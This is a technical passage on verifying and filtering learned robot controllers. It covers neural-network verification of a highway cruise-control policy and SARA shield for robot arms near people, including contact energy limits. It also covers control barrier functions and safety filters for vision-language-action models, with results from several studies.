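Prebet and colleagues trace the failures to training that rarely exposed the network to dangerous situations. The other cars in the simulator follow a model that traffic researchers designed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard. The simulator also always gave the learning car full braking power, although the specification guarantees less, and it seems to have started runs from only a small part of the permitted states. Teuber and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network that steered an airship. It performed very well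 on average, but NCubeV showed that unlikely gusts could make it fail in large parts of its input space.

A network that fails verification can still be used behind a filter. Monitoring or shielding reduced the first network's crashes in the emergency-stop tests from 996 to zero and raised its average reward, the score used to train it, from 5.4 to 16.5.

Prebet and colleagues designed the second network to be easier to verify. They kept it to two layers of 16 neurons because the time needed to list all unsafe regions grows exponentially with network size. They also simplified the task by fixing the braking strength.

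This network passed its tests despite having 11,059 unsafe regions. That count doesn't show how much of the input space the regions fill, and random tests can easily miss small regions, even when there are many. The regions still matter because the safety theorem covers a car that starts anywhere inside the invariant. A violation is weaker evidence of danger for a robot with a restricted starting position. A carrier that always starts at rest in an empty bay might never reach the violating state, but the engineer would have to prove a tighter invariant to rule that state out.

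Even a successful verification of the second network would have left a gap, because the network received the positions and speeds of up to five cars, including its own, while the dL proof covers only two. Prebet and colleagues therefore assumed that each further car ahead was faster than the one behind it, which is false when a queue brakes from the front.

### When the simulator and the specification disagree

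Besides the "brake" command that could make a car speed up, Prebet and colleagues found less visible problems in the simulator. It occasionally produced speeds outside the limits in the specification, so they had to adjust the speed limits in the shield's check. One setting takes the lowest and highest acceleration. If a user enters a list of permitted accelerations instead, the simulator accepts it and calculates its own values between the first two.

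The simulator's coarse time steps caused 181 crashes in standard traffic and 40 in braking traffic, all despite full braking. The simulator moves each car with Euler's method, which in its simplest form keeps the car at its initial speed throughout each step. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop, but the method gives 41 m with ten steps per second and 40.1 m with a hundred. A car with 40.5 m of free road would therefore crash in the coarse simulation but stop safely on a real road. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, almost all the crashes that the network itself had caused remained.

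In this case the proof exposed an error in the simulator. The model used in the proof can also be wrong, and a disagreement between the two is not enough to tell which one is. Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct because a written specification supported it, and they acknowledge that such a specification may not always exist. Engineers can get a third source of evidence by measuring how far a factory robot actually travels after a brake command.

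### How large a network can be

Results for networks of very different sizes all go by the name of verification. The table compares what they cover.

| Example | Size | Inputs that vary | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance, Teuber and colleagues | 270 ReLU units | 3 | every state in the range analysed, for unlimited time |
| Cruise control, Teuber and colleagues | 256 ReLU units | 2 | every state in the range analysed, for unlimited time |
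| 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues | at most 1,000 neurons | at most 12 | a limited set of starting states, mostly for seconds |
| Image recognition benchmark from 2025 | 138 million parameters | up to 150,528 | limited changes to the pixels of selected images |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), is the source for the last row, which has by far the largest network and the narrowest property. A proof that one image keeps its label when some pixels change slightly doesn't cover any other image. Teuber and colleagues estimated in 2024 that their 270 units were at the limit of what could be verified over a network's full input range. Earlier methods for proving safety over unlimited time had handled about 30 neurons in similar settings.

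The number of inputs can matter more than the number of parameters. The 2025 competition included networks with up to 67 million parameters and a special, mostly empty structure. Tools had to analyse their entire input range, which was realistic because the networks had only two inputs. Tools often divide the inputs into boxes and analyse each box separately. With ten divisions per input, two inputs give 100 boxes and twelve give a trillion. In the 2026 competition, one tool split the starting states of a small drone into 1,024 subsets and took almost an hour to verify five seconds of flight.

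Many robot policies are far outside this range. A single colour image of the size in the benchmark gives a network 150,528 inputs, and vision-language-action models, which take camera images, can have billions of parameters. VerSAILLE would also need an invariant stated in terms of the network's inputs. That is easy for distance and speed, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels mean that a person is 1.4 m away. A designer who wants a proof about the network itself therefore has to keep the network small and give it only a few measured quantities as inputs. For a large policy, the realistic option is to check its commands at run time.

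Prebet and colleagues noted in 2025 that the common language for stating verification problems could not express curved conditions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version of the language can, and that every benchmark in the main track was available in it. Some tools still had to use the old version when they encountered a construct they didn't support. A shared language makes it easier to give robot safety conditions to many tools, but the conditions are still as hard to solve.

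### Training a network so that it can be verified

Changing how a network is trained can make it much easier to verify without changing its size. Sasaki and colleagues describe a test of this with a simulated robot that has six seconds to drive around an obstacle to its goal. They compare two versions of its controller, each with two layers of 64 neurons. The first learned in the usual way, from one state at a time. The second learned from small sets of states, and each weight update took the whole set into account. Training on sets encourages the network to respond similarly to similar states, so the calculated reachable set grows more slowly.

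| Tool | Usual training | Training with sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | could not verify | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | 33 s |

The gain ranges from sixfold to 180-fold for the two tools that could verify both versions. JuliaReach could verify only the improved version. But the network has only 128 neurons in its hidden layers and the guarantee covers only six seconds, so the experiment does not show that training can make networks with many millions of parameters verifiable.

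Training also has to make the network safe, which is a separate problem. The second highway network still failed, although it was small and its training included emergency stops. Retraining on counterexamples worked much better for the cruise-control network, whose task was simpler. The network must be verified again after every change to its weights, whereas a controller monitor stays valid when they change.

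### Trusting the verifier

In a VerSAILLE proof, the small core of KeYmaera X checks the dL part, but the network part relies on a verifier that is ordinary software and may contain bugs. The competitions penalize wrong answers heavily, giving a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of test problems in which every network has a violation that is deliberately hard to find, so a tool that declares one of these networks safe probably has a bug.

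Rounding causes a subtler problem because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the network on the robot computes with a limited number of digits. If the cart in the example worked by hand had a control cycle just under a third of a second, its safety margin would be close to zero, and a rounding error could change whether a command passes.

Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample overrules another tool's proof only if it satisfies the conditions exactly when run on a specified version of the software. The organisers concede that this software also rounds numbers, so borderline cases may come out differently on another computer.

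Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, include rounding errors in their calculations. The factory computer that runs the network may also round differently from the one used for the analysis. An engineer can allow for this by requiring the network to pass the monitor's check with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, wherever the envelope leaves room for that margin.

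## Robot arms near people: reachable sets and verified stopping

In the mobile-robot proof, one speed and the distance to each obstacle were enough to decide whether the robot could stop in time. A robot arm usually has six or seven joints, and turning the joint nearest the base moves every link beyond it. A worker's hand can be far from the gripper and still close to the robot's elbow.

A learned policy makes this harder because it can send the arm somewhere new several times a second, so nobody can check its paths in advance. People are also much closer to an arm than to a goods carrier. Someone at the same bench is within the arm's reach for most of the shift, so stopping it whenever anybody came near would leave it idle for most of the time. According to the overview in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), researchers often make arms safe by exploiting their structure instead of applying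 general safe-control tools directly. They use the chain of links, simple shapes that enclose the space each link sweeps, and braking manoeuvres.

Jakob Thumm, Matthias Althoff and co-authors at the Technical University of Munich developed SARA shield, a safety filter that uses all three. The name stands for safe autonomous human-robot collaboration through reachability analysis. SARA shield calculates, while the arm is running, whether the next small piece of movement leaves enough time to stop, whereas KeYmaera X proves one formula in advance for every state of the carrier.

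### One cycle of the shield

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, ran a learned policy at five decisions per second and the shield at 250 checks per second. The policy's action is a set of target angles for the joints. Each check has five steps:

1. The shield takes the planned movement towards the policy's target, but only its next 4 ms.
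2. It appends a braking movement that brings the arm to a complete stop. The arm brakes along the path it was already following, so it doesn't swing out somewhere unexpected.
3. It calculates the reachable set of every body part, meaning all the space that part could occupy before the arm is at rest, and the space that each robot link sweeps in the same time.
4. It tests whether any body part's space overlaps any link's space.
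5. If nothing overlaps, the arm executes the 4 ms of planned movement. Otherwise, it executes the last braking movement that passed the test.

The shield plans slightly ahead, so a checked movement is ready when the arm needs it. It runs 50 checks for every decision the policy makes, so if a hand appears just after the policy has chosen a target, the shield can react long before the next decision. The arm can also stop braking as soon as a new check succeeds.

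The overlap test has to be fast, so the shield represents body parts and robot links as capsules. A capsule is a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end, made up of all points within a fixed distance (the radius) of a line segment. Two capsules overlap exactly when the distance between their line segments is at most the sum of their radii. A check took 0.5 ms on average in the 2022 study.

In that study, a joint turning at its top speed of 2 rad/s needed about 0.225 s to stop. A hand moving at 2 m/s could cover 0.46 m during the braking and the 4 ms before it, so a capsule around the hand with a radius of 5 cm would grow to a radius of 0.51 m. If the capsule around a link's whole braking movement has a radius of 15 cm, the center lines of the two capsules must be more than 0.66 m apart. At 0.5 rad/s the joint stops in 0.075 s, and a separation of 0.36 m is enough. An arm that is too close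 to a person to move at full speed can therefore often keep moving more slowly.

### Why the guarantee has no time limit

A completely stopped arm is in an invariably safe state, which means that it stays safe whatever people do next. Someone can still walk into it, as passive safety allows. The rest is an induction over control cycles:

1. The arm starts at rest.
2. Suppose that at the beginning of a cycle the arm has a verified braking movement in reserve. If the new check succeeds, the arm executes the next piece of planned movement, and the braking movement appended to it becomes the new reserve. If the check fails, the arm uses the old reserve.
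3. In both cases, the arm begins the next cycle either at rest or with a verified way to stop.

The invariant is that the arm always has a verified way to stop. A check remains valid in later cycles because it already allowed for everything a person could do until the arm came to rest. The person may be closer at the next measurement, but they will still be inside the reachable set as long as the assumptions hold.

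Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation on a six-joint arm fixed to a table. A simulated person, animated from a motion-capture recording, walked up to the table and used a wrench. The arm's first task was to reach random positions. It had a dangerous collision in about 20% of training episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both versions reached about 65% of their goals by the end of training. About 10% of the shielded arm's episodes ended with the person walking into the stationary arm, and another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the goal.

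In the second task, the person stood in the way of the shortest path. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% during the second half. It never learned to get round the person, but the shielded arm did. A collision ended the episode, so the shield gave the policy more chances to explore beyond the person. The study used only one recording, with small random changes to its position and starting time, and no physical arm.

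### What has to be true about people and the arm

The first assumption is that the shield receives the position of every body part with a known maximum error and delay. It enlarges the human capsules to allow for both. At a human speed of 1.6 m/s, an error of up to 5 cm and a delay of up to 50 ms add 13 cm. If the delay is actually 150 ms, a hand can be 16 cm outside the space the shield calculated for it. The experiments used motion tracking, which few factories have at every workstation.

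The shield also assumes that no body part approaches faster than a fixed speed. Thumm and Althoff used 2 m/s in 2022, and the later version of the shield, described in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, uses 1.6 m/s. As in the mobile-robot proof, people may move in any direction within this limit. But a hand moving at 3 m/s covers 0.69 m while the arm in the example brakes from full speed, 23 cm more than it would cover at 2 m/s.

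Finally, the arm has to follow its planned and braking movements. The 2022 study assumed it does so exactly. The later version allows a limited deviation and enlarges the link capsules to cover it. If the arm picks up a part heavier than modeled, it may stop late or leave its path by more than this limit. Such an error affects the braking movement, on which the whole induction depends.

### Testing an arm against its model

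Engineers can estimate how far an arm deviates from its planned movement by measuring it. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a systematic way to do this. They call a model reachset-conformant if, for every permitted starting state and command, its predicted set of outcomes contains everything the real machine could do:

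`outcomes predicted by the model ⊇ outcomes of the real machine`

If this holds at every time step and no predicted outcome is a collision, the real machine will not collide either.

Engineers can't test every starting state and command, so they work from a finite set of recordings. They begin with an ordinary model that predicts a single outcome, then add disturbances of limited size. They choose the limits to keep the predicted sets small while still containing every recorded outcome. For example, if a joint's measured angle differs from the prediction by up to 0.004 rad in braking tests, the deviation at a point 0.8 m from the joint is up to 3.2 mm, which engineers would add to the radius of the link's capsule. If a new gripper raises the angular deviation to 0.01 rad, the old model no longer conforms, and the margin has to grow to 8 mm.

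A single recording outside the predicted set proves that the model doesn't conform, but recordings inside it support only a statistical guarantee. They provide little evidence about conditions that the tests left out, such as a heavier load or a worn brake. When a machine changes, Lützow and colleagues enlarge the uncertainty immediately as a precaution and recalibrate it once they have new measurements.

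Their main theoretical result is that connecting conformant models, including in feedback loops, preserves conformance. For an arm with six joints and three possible gearboxes for each, this could mean testing 18 individual joints instead of 729 complete arms. Their experiments, however, were on a car brake. For robots, according to the SARA shield researchers, *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) used conformance checking to guarantee a limit on the tracking error. The SARA shield experiments used a standard feedback controller, so the limit remains an assumption for the arm in those tests.

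### Allowing contact

A robot that always stops before a person can touch it cannot hand over a part. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), a set of simulated tasks for training collaborative robots, therefore adds a mode that slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any possible contact. This avoids pain, but at that speed the arm takes two seconds to move one centimetre.

The later version of SARA shield uses power and force limiting, so the robot arm may still be moving when it touches a person if the impact is weak enough. The permitted impact depends on whether the person can recoil, as a hand can in open space but not when it is clamped between the arm and a table. The study cites experiments in which critical skin injuries from sharp objects required impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamping.

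The shield treats every possible contact as clamping unless it can rule this out. It has several ways to do so:

- The body part cannot reach a wall, a table or a second robot link in the time considered.
- The gap between the link and the other surface is wider than the body part. The shield uses body measurements that 95% of people do not exceed, and someone has to inform it if a larger person works there.
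- Every point on the link is moving away from the surface. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, since one end of a rotating link can move away from a table while the other end comes down on it.
- The robot's design prevents the two links from closing on a body part.

The shield also combines body parts that may be touching, because two stacked hands, for example, are thicker than one. It adds their thicknesses and applies the lowest of their clamping limits.

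Next, the shield calculates how much kinetic energy the arm could bring to a contact with link i:

`T_i = ½ · q̇ᵀ · E_i · B(q) · E_i · q̇`

Here q̇ contains the joint speeds, and B(q) describes how the arm's mass is distributed in its current posture. The matrix E_i sets the speeds of all joints beyond link i to zero, because those joints do not move the link. If contact is possible, T_i has to stay below the limit for that body part, type of contact and shape of link. The table shows some of these limits, in joules:

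| Body part | Blunt, clamped | Blunt, free | Edge, clamped | Edge, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

At one contact point in the experiments, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg, meaning it hit like a loose object of that mass. With this mass, an edge may approach a hand at up to 0.42 m/s in open space, but only 0.10 m/s if it could clamp the hand.

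The table's limits for blunt contact come from the final draft of the 2025 robot safety standard, ISO 10218-2. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* reports that the standard lists pain thresholds for 29 body regions in an informative annex. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the thresholds to research that included a study in Mainz of how much slow pressure 100 healthy adults could take before it began to hurt. For short impacts, the standard doubles the permitted force except on the face and skull. The table's limits for sharp shapes are based on skin damage instead of pain. They come from injury experiments on substitutes for human tissue, and the free-contact values assume that human skin behaves like the animal dew claws used in some of the experiments.

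Permitting contact requires two more assumptions. The first is that the shield has a map of every fixed object against which the arm could clamp someone. If a worker leaves a heavy trolley beside the arm and nobody adds it to the map, the shield may apply the limit for free contact to a hand trapped against the trolley. The second is that people do not move into a harmful contact, so the impact speed never exceeds the robot's speed. Impact energy grows with the square of the impact speed, so if a link moves at 0.25 m/s and a hand swings into it at 1.6 m/s, the hand absorbs about 55 times as much energy as it would if it were still. The stopping version of the shield does not need this second assumption because its arm is already at rest on contact.

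The energy check only limits the initial impact. If the arm keeps pressing against a clamped hand, another mechanism has to detect the force and release the hand. In the experiments, a force sensor did this within 100 ms. The shield also doesn't cover work that depends on continuous contact, such as grinding or massage. Zhang, Dai and colleagues explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) that the equations of motion change abruptly between free movement, impact, sticking and sliding, so a single smooth safety condition often fails at the transitions.

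### Is the standard's simple method enough?

ISO 10218-2 has simpler rules for power and force limiting. It estimates the mass behind an impact as half the arm's moving mass plus the payload, and its reduced-speed mode treats contact as safe below 0.25 m/s. *A General Safety Framework* argues that neither rule gives a formal guarantee for every collaborative robot.

The mass estimate ignores the arm's posture and the direction of contact. A stretched arm gives way easily when pushed sideways but hardly at all when pushed along its length. Zanella and colleagues calculated the effects for a Panda, a light seven-joint arm, without a tool. Using the standard's estimate of 5.5 kg for every posture, instead of the actual effective mass, lowered the average speed limit for contact with the chest from 1.55 m/s to 57% of that value. The estimate therefore usually errs on the safe side, but it permits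 speeds that are too high in postures where the effective mass is greater than 5.5 kg.

The fixed speed of 0.25 m/s has a similar weakness. At that speed, an effective mass of 4.26 kg has 0.13 J of kinetic energy, which is over six times the limit for clamping a hand with an edge and slightly more than the limit for a blunt contact with the face. A blunt link exceeds the limit for a hand if its effective mass is above 15.7 kg. The reduced-speed mode only permits blunt shapes, so the edge is arguably outside the standard's scope. But Zanella and colleagues also calculate an average limit of only 0.217 m/s for the Panda's contact with the face, even without clamping. For the chest, however, 0.25 m/s is much slower than necessary.

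SARA shield has a weakness of its own in free contact. Zanella and colleagues model an impact as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for the soft tissue. When a robot with effective mass m_R hits a body part with effective mass m_H at speed v, the tissue has to absorb

`½ · (m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H)) · v²`

A 4.26 kg robot that hits a free hand of 0.6 kg passes only 12% of its kinetic energy to the tissue. For the thigh of a standing person, to which the standard assigns the whole body mass of 75 kg, the figure is 95%. A clamped body part has to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy. Zanella and colleagues therefore criticise methods that compare all of this energy with what the tissue can absorb, since these treat every contact as clamping. They do not discuss SARA shield, but the objection applies to its limits for blunt contact. In the free-hand example, the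 arm could move 2.8 times as fast as those limits allow without exceeding what the tissue can absorb.

For actual clamping, Zanella and colleagues find that the standard's formula may instead underestimate the risk, because it still assumes that the body part can recoil. The difference is greatest for the neck, hands and arms. Counting all the energy, as SARA shield does, is the right choice for clamping.

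A newer method uses a control barrier function to limit only the kinetic energy of movement towards the expected contact. An arm passing in front of a worker can therefore keep its speed, provided the robot has correctly identified where contact would happen. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (2026) reports four experiments in which the method allowed faster movement and lowered peak contact forces.

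### How much work the arm gets done

In the contact study, researchers compared SARA shield with other methods by recording six people at five tasks, including building a tower of blocks, putting in screws and assembling robot modules. They then simulated a Schunk LWA 4P arm moving blocks back and forth beside these people under each method. The efficiency in the table is the share of its movement that the arm completed, compared with an arm without protection.

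| Method | Efficiency, blunt tool | Efficiency, sharp tool | Proved safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 6.8% | yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% | no |
| Stop at the last possible moment, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% | 59.2% | yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | 64.5% | no |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming the person stands still | 83.4% | 80.4% | no |
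| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | 82.3% | yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% | yes |

Allowing contact gives the largest gain, and distinguishing free contact from clamping adds another ten points. The sharp tool improves because its limits are much higher in free contact, but the blunt tool's published limits are the same for both types of contact, so they don't explain its improvement.

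The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary arm, so the recordings do not show how people react to a moving arm. In a further test, they shared the space with a moving arm. SARA shield achieved 93.7% and the stopping method 55.9%, close to the simulated results.

The researchers also tested whether the shield kept the arm within its limits. They made the arm press a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts, using four tool shapes, five body parts and five repetitions of each combination. None of the 100 measurements exceeded the permitted force. To test free contact, they had the arm hit pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kg and used the height of each swing to determine how much energy the pendulum had received. This was always below the limit set for the arm. But a pendulum receives all the arm's energy only in a perfectly elastic collision between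 equal masses, so the swing can underestimate the arm's energy. The tests also cannot show that the limits prevent injury.

### Smaller sets and gentler corrections

Much of the remaining caution comes from assuming that a person could move at top speed in any direction. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced the reachable sets based on this assumption with sets from a learned model that predicts where each joint of the body will be over the next 0.4 s. The median volume of the sets fell from 0.686 m³ to 0.090 m³. The researchers connected the model to the version of SARA shield that stops the robot before contact. In all their tests on a real Franka arm, the arm was at rest before the operator could reach it.

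The original sets contain every movement below the speed limit, whereas the smaller sets contain the person's true position only with a chosen probability, and only if people move like those in the calibration data. Thumm and colleagues also removed all movements faster than 2 m/s from their test data, so the results don't cover a sudden lunge above that speed.

*X-Safe* (2026) lets the filter correct an unsafe action instead of replacing it with a stop. The filter calculates a set of safe actions around the arm's current state and moves the policy's proposed action into that set. For example, if a proposed movement would take the elbow too close to a person, the filter can alter it just enough to keep the elbow clear.

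## Barrier functions and large learned robot policies

A control barrier function lets a safety filter change a command only as much as safety requires, so the robot can often keep working instead of stopping. The function, written h, takes the state of the robot and its surroundings and returns a number that is zero or positive where the system is safe. The controller has to satisfy the condition

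`rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h`

where γ is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h starts at zero or above and the condition holds at every moment, h never becomes negative. So h ≥ 0 is an invariant, as in the dL proofs, but here the robot enforces it with a fresh calculation in every control cycle.

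The learned policy proposes a command, and the filter looks for the nearest command u that satisfies the condition:

`minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to: rate of change of h under u ≥ −γ·h`

For most robot models, the rate of change of h depends linearly on the command. The task is then a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve within milliseconds. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter returns it unchanged.

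### Keeping 25 cm away from a person

Suppose a robot moves straight towards a stationary object at distance d and can set its speed instantly. Let h = d − 0.25 m and γ = 2 per second. Then h falls at the robot's speed, so the condition limits that speed to 2·h.

At a distance of 0.75 m, h is 0.5 and the robot may approach the object at up to 1 m/s. The filter leaves a command of 0.8 m/s from the policy unchanged and lowers a command of 1.5 m/s to 1 m/s. A robot that always drives at the limit is 0.32 m from the object one second later and never comes closer than 0.25 m.

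If the object is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap may still shrink at no more than 1 m/s, so the robot has to retreat at 0.6 m/s. When the gap is 0.25 m, the robot has to retreat as fast as the person walks.

An arm on a fixed base soon runs out of room to retreat, and a mobile robot has a top speed. If the robot can retreat at no more than 1 m/s, no command satisfies the condition once the person is closer than 0.55 m. The theorem still holds, because it only covers robots that satisfy the condition at every moment. This choice of h is also stricter than passive safety, because h becomes negative when a person walks up to a stopped robot, even though the robot is not at fault.

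The theorem also requires an accurate model of the robot's motion. Suppose the robot is 0.75 m from the person and approaching at 1 m/s when the person starts walking, and it can accelerate or brake at no more than 2.5 m/s². It needs 0.64 s to reach the required retreat speed, but the two collide after 0.35 s, while the robot is still moving forward at 0.13 m/s.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, therefore distinguishes candidate barrier functions from valid ones. A function is valid only if every state in the claimed safe set has a command that satisfies the condition within the robot's true limits. If researchers assume this without checking it, Kim argues, their safety claim is a tautology: the robot is safe because they assumed that some controller keeps it safe. In the example, h = d − 0.25 m is valid for a stationary object but only a candidate for a walking person.

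*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) points out that the value of h does not measure how safe a state is. Replacing h with h³ leaves the safe set unchanged, but with the same γ it lowers the permitted speed at 0.75 m from 1 m/s to 0.33 m/s. If the optimisation has no solution, there may be no safe command, or the chosen function may fail to identify one.

### Separation monitoring on an industrial arm

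A better choice of h for a robot near people accounts for the distance the robot needs to stop. Parma and colleagues set h to the smallest distance they predict between the person and the arm while the arm reacts and brakes, minus the 0.25 m margin. They base the prediction on the person's measured motion, as described earlier. A camera tracks 18 points on the person's body, and the filter adds a constraint for each relevant pair of human and robot points, 500 times a second.

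They compared three controllers on a UR10e, an industrial arm with six joints:

- The baseline slows the arm along its planned path according to the standard separation formula.
- Method I picks the acceleration closest to the one its tracking controller wants, and lets the arm leave its path.
- Method II can slow the task down as well as leave the path, but limits how far each joint may deviate.

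Each controller repeated a pick-and-place task in simulation for 15,000 seconds, beside a person whose movements came from the same recording.

| | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Average time per lap | 366 s | 15 s | 19 s |
| Path points reached | 100% | 62.9% | 92.9% |
| Mean path error, simulation | stays on path | 3.8 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Mean path error, real arm | stays on path | 2.3 cm | 1.1 cm |

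Method I completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its path points, so many of those laps would have been useless in production. Its detours also took the arm into the operator's workspace. Method II is more practical and still completed 19 times as many laps as the baseline. Unlike the baseline, both new methods use measured human motion and may leave the path, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

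Parma and colleagues do not report a count of safety violations, but their plot of a test with the real arm and a live person shows moments when h was negative and the arm was still moving towards the person. This happened when the person approached too quickly for the arm to reverse in time. A negative h means that the predicted gap is below 25 cm and the invariant has failed. This need not lead to contact, but it makes the study's conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety too strong. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin for such cases. A guarantee would also require proof that h is valid within the arm's acceleration limits, for every way a person might move.

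When no command satisfies all the constraints, the controller brakes as hard as the motors allow and pauses the task. If the arm has left its permitted band around the path, the controller temporarily widens the band. If the solver misses its 2 ms deadline, which happened in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes, the controller repeats the previous command. Full braking is a sensible fallback, but this controller starts it only after the constraints have become impossible to satisfy. SARA shield, by contrast, verifies a complete stop before it permits each movement.

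### A filter for vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are far too large for the network proofs described earlier, but a barrier filter, like a controller monitor, needs only the model's commands and the positions of the robot and its obstacles. Many recent studies test such filters on π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence that outputs several actions at a time. They often use SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that place an obstacle near the target or in the arm's way but include no people.

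Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their filter works as follows:

1. Depth sensors produce a map of the occupied space.
2. The filter calculates h from the map by solving Poisson's equation, which gives a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. Along a line between two boxes 0.4 m apart, for example, h could be x·(0.4 − x), where x is the distance from the first box.
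3. It places sample points all over the arm's surface and enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between points, so that the surface between the points is covered too.
4. Each point adds a constraint on the joint speeds. Within these constraints, the filter follows the policy's planned movement as closely as it can.
5. When the gripper picks something up, the filter adds points around that object.

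Updating the filter with a 1 cm map of the whole workspace took 262 ms, which is too slow for moving obstacles. Using a 3 cm map combined with a 1 cm map of the task area reduced the update time to 8.5 ms.

The table shows results from 1,600 simulated episodes per method. VLSA is an earlier filter that protects only the gripper, and only from the obstacle it rates most dangerous.

| | π0.5 alone | VLSA | VLPSA, held object ignored | VLPSA |
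|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 91.2% |
| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 52.2% | 55.5% |
| Task completed without collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 38.0% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but also completed fewer tasks, so the two were about equal at completing tasks safely. Which is better depends on how bad a collision would be. If the obstacle might be someone's hand, avoiding collisions matters most.

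VLPSA comes with a theorem, but the arm still collided in 8.8% of episodes. The theorem assumes that the map contains every obstacle, that a held object stays fixed in the gripper, and that the arm moves at the commanded joint speeds. Wilkinson and colleagues found that each assumption can fail, even with the simulator's noiseless sensors. Some obstacles were never in view, and some objects slipped after the gripper closed. The simulator also calculates contacts using simplified shapes that can be larger than the visible objects. Touching one of these shapes can push the arm off its commanded motion and into the visible object.

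The definition of h also assumes that the joints can move at any speed. Real arms have speed limits, so by Kim's standard h may be only a candidate barrier function for them. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding a fast obstacle can require speeds the arm cannot reach, and that the map lags behind anything that moves quickly.

They also ran the filter on a real Franka FR3 arm whose policy had learned to put a banana in a bowl. In the trial they report, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace, h stayed positive throughout, and the arm completed the task twice. To let the arm touch the banana and the bowl, the filter erases a box around each of them from the map. This would need care in a factory, because the filter could also erase a worker's hand if it is inside such a box.

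### What other filters assume about the scene

Every filter has to separate the objects the robot should touch from those it should avoid. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, use the policy itself to identify the object to touch. They found that one of π0.5's attention heads, a part of the network that weights regions of the image, reliably concentrates on the object the arm is heading for. Their filter exempts that object and treats all other tracked objects as obstacles. If no object stands out clearly, the filter treats every tracked object as an obstacle.

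*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) protects a single named hazard. A vision-language model names the hazard at the start, a detector finds it, and the filter tracks its movement in the camera image. The filter models the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids.

*X-Safe* needs a complete geometric model of the scene, which it uses to test sample arm positions for collisions. Its experiments used smaller learned policies and a human operator with a joystick, but no vision-language-action model.

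| Filter | Protected part of the robot | Obstacles | Main assumptions about the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | whole arm and held object | everything in the map except the task's own objects | sensors see every obstacle; obstacles move slowly enough |
| Park and colleagues | end of the arm | every tracked object except the apparent target | the tracker recognises each obstacle; the policy is heading for the right object |
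| Agarwal | gripper, wrist and forearm | one named hazard | the system names the right hazard; it keeps its shape, height and orientation |
| *X-Safe* | whole arm | every object in the geometric model | the model is correct; objects stay still between updates |

None of these assumptions fits a busy workstation well. Park and colleagues trained their tracker on objects the robot can handle, so it might not treat a worker's arm as an obstacle. The attention head also indicates where the policy is heading even when the policy is reaching for the wrong object, and the filter then exempts that object.

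Updating the obstacles' positions during an episode greatly reduced collisions when the obstacles moved. On tasks with moving obstacles, π0.5 alone collided in 76% of episodes on average. A filter that used only the obstacle's starting position lowered this to 71%, while the attention-guided filter lowered it to 27%. With stationary obstacles, the starting-position filter had somewhat fewer collisions than the attention-guided one, 21% against 27%, but it was given the obstacle's true position by the simulator.

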